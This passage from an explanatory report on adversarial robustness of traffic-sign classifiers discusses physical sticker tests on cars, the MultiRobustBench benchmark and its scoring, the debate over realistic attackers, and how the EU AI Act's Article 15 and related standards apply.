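| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The estimate for SIB's appearing attack was 87.6%, so someone who looked only at hiding attacks would greatly overestimate how much the memory improves the car's safety.

The estimates for hiding attacks are probably too low. The formulas treat the chances as independent, but some are only a twentieth of a second apart. Pictures taken that close together are nearly identical, so an attack that works on one will usually work on the other.

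Memory also does not explain the pattern in the car park, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that two attacks fooled had it. The cars' networks probably differed too much from the public detectors for most of the stickers to transfer. The low speed may also have helped the cars, since a car at 5 miles per hour takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign, compared with less than four seconds at 30.

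For the example classifier, the developers should test the finished car at normal speeds with printed stickers, and include false signs as well as hidden ones. Accuracy on single images cannot replace this test, because the rest of the system can make an attack harder or easier.

### MultiRobustBench: nine kinds of attack

A digital benchmark can cover more kinds of change than one norm does. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack:

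- changes within an ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ limit
- two attacks on the values that the JPEG format stores, one with an ℓ1 limit and one with an ℓ∞ limit
- ReColor, which shifts colours
- StAdv, which moves pixels slightly
- elastic distortion, which warps the image
- changes within a limit on LPIPS, the neural measure of visible difference

Each type has 20 strengths, which makes 180 attacks per network. To score a network on one of them, Dai and colleagues compare it with a specialist, a ResNet-18 trained against exactly that attack:

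score = 100 × (network's accuracy under attack) / (specialist's accuracy under attack)

They call this the competitiveness ratio. It accounts for some attacks being harder to resist than others. The next table is an invented example with three attacks.

| Attack | Network | Specialist | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 54% | 60% | 90 |
| ReColor | 35% | 70% | 50 |
| Elastic | 2% | 50% | 4 |

The network's average score is 48 and its worst score is 4. MultiRobustBench has one leaderboard for each.

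The best average in the paper was 67.76, for a network trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks with extra data. The best worst-case score was 3.30, for a network trained on LPIPS attacks. A network that gave every image the same label would keep 10% accuracy under any attack, so its worst-case score would be at least 10, higher than that of every defended network.

Elastic distortion and StAdv were generally the hardest attacks. No network had an average score above 38.48 across the elastic strengths or 50.35 across the StAdv strengths. In a separate experiment, extra generated images raised the average score but barely changed the worst score. Larger ResNets tended to score lower than smaller ones, although they usually score higher when tested with a single norm. Advice on training for a high RobustBench score may therefore not help against a wider range of attacks.

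Dai and colleagues also compute a stability constant, the largest jump in accuracy between attacks of similar difficulty. A large value means that a network's accuracy may drop sharply just outside the conditions it was trained for. The MultiRobustBench website advises using the constant only to compare defences trained against the same threat model.

The benchmark covers only CIFAR-10 and leaves out stickers and whole-image rotations. A separate benchmark, CARBEN, combines ℓ∞ changes with rotations and hue shifts. Dai and colleagues consider such whole-image changes weaker than attacks that adjust each pixel, but rotated signs are much more common than signs with optimised distortions. The developers of the sign classifier should therefore test both kinds of change.

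### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that papers on small perturbations seldom describe a realistic attacker who would be limited to them. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. This attack would work even against a perfect classifier, and no test of the network would measure it.

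In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023), Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues point to evidence that people who evade deployed machine-learning systems mostly use simple tactics. If so, a company that spends its whole security budget on white-box tests may be preparing for the wrong kind of attack.

Defenders of worst-case testing reply that weaker attackers may also be able to exploit the faults a strong attack finds. The tests on commercial cars give this some support. The designer of the two stickers that worked used gradients from public detectors, and so needed nothing from the carmaker. Putting up a sticker takes even less skill. As Hingun and colleagues point out, one design can be used on every sign of the same type, so a single expert could supply many vandals.

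The same tests also limit the reply, since 28 of the 30 combinations failed, and the MultiRobustBench results limit it further. A fault that lets an attacker succeed with tiny pixel changes may be largely unrelated to the one that a sticker or a warped image exploits, and repairing one can leave the other in place. The reply is strongest when the weaker attacker makes the same kind of change as the test.

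Small-norm attacks are easy to run and repeat, so they are useful for finding faults during development, and a very low score against them is a good reason to investigate. But they are weak evidence of how often a deployed car will fail. To judge that risk, developers need physical tests and an estimate of what someone would gain from an attack. They also need protection against crude tricks such as covering a road sign.

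### Laws and standards

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks. They must also state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions. The article does not specify an attack, a norm or a minimum robust accuracy. Under the article, the Commission is to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods.

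The EU postponed these rules in 2026, partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the supporting standards. A system that conforms to such a standard counts as meeting the corresponding legal requirement. By October 2026, the bodies had published only one, on quality management. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated that month, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

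Article 15 will not apply directly to the sign classifier in a car. Squire Patton Boggs' *ai act and the auto sector*, a law firm's guide, explains that an AI safety component counts as high-risk if it needs third-party assessment under the EU's vehicle approval rules, but only some of the Act's provisions then apply directly. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) text gives the amended list of those provisions, which does not include Article 15. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, also expects vehicle law to remain the main source of rules. A similar classifier could still fall under Article 15 if it were a safety component of transport infrastructure, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists as an example of a high-risk use.

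Developers of high-risk AI systems that fall under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of digital products, can also satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 by meeting certain conditions in that law. The 2026 amendment wrote this existing rule into the AI Act. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte and colleagues, 2025), a legal and technical analysis, had found shortcomings in Article 15 and shown that its terms differ from those of machine-learning research. For instance, researchers would call resistance to adversarial examples "robustness", while the Act treats it as cybersecurity.

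Three other official documents set neither a robust accuracy that every image classifier must reach nor an attack that every one must withstand, so developers have to choose the tests and justify the threshold themselves. NIST's 2025 taxonomy gives attacks and defences common names, and is guidance rather than law. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029 describes ways to assess the robustness of neural networks, and its second part deals with formal proofs. ETSI, a European standards body, has published baseline security requirements for AI that include testing before release.
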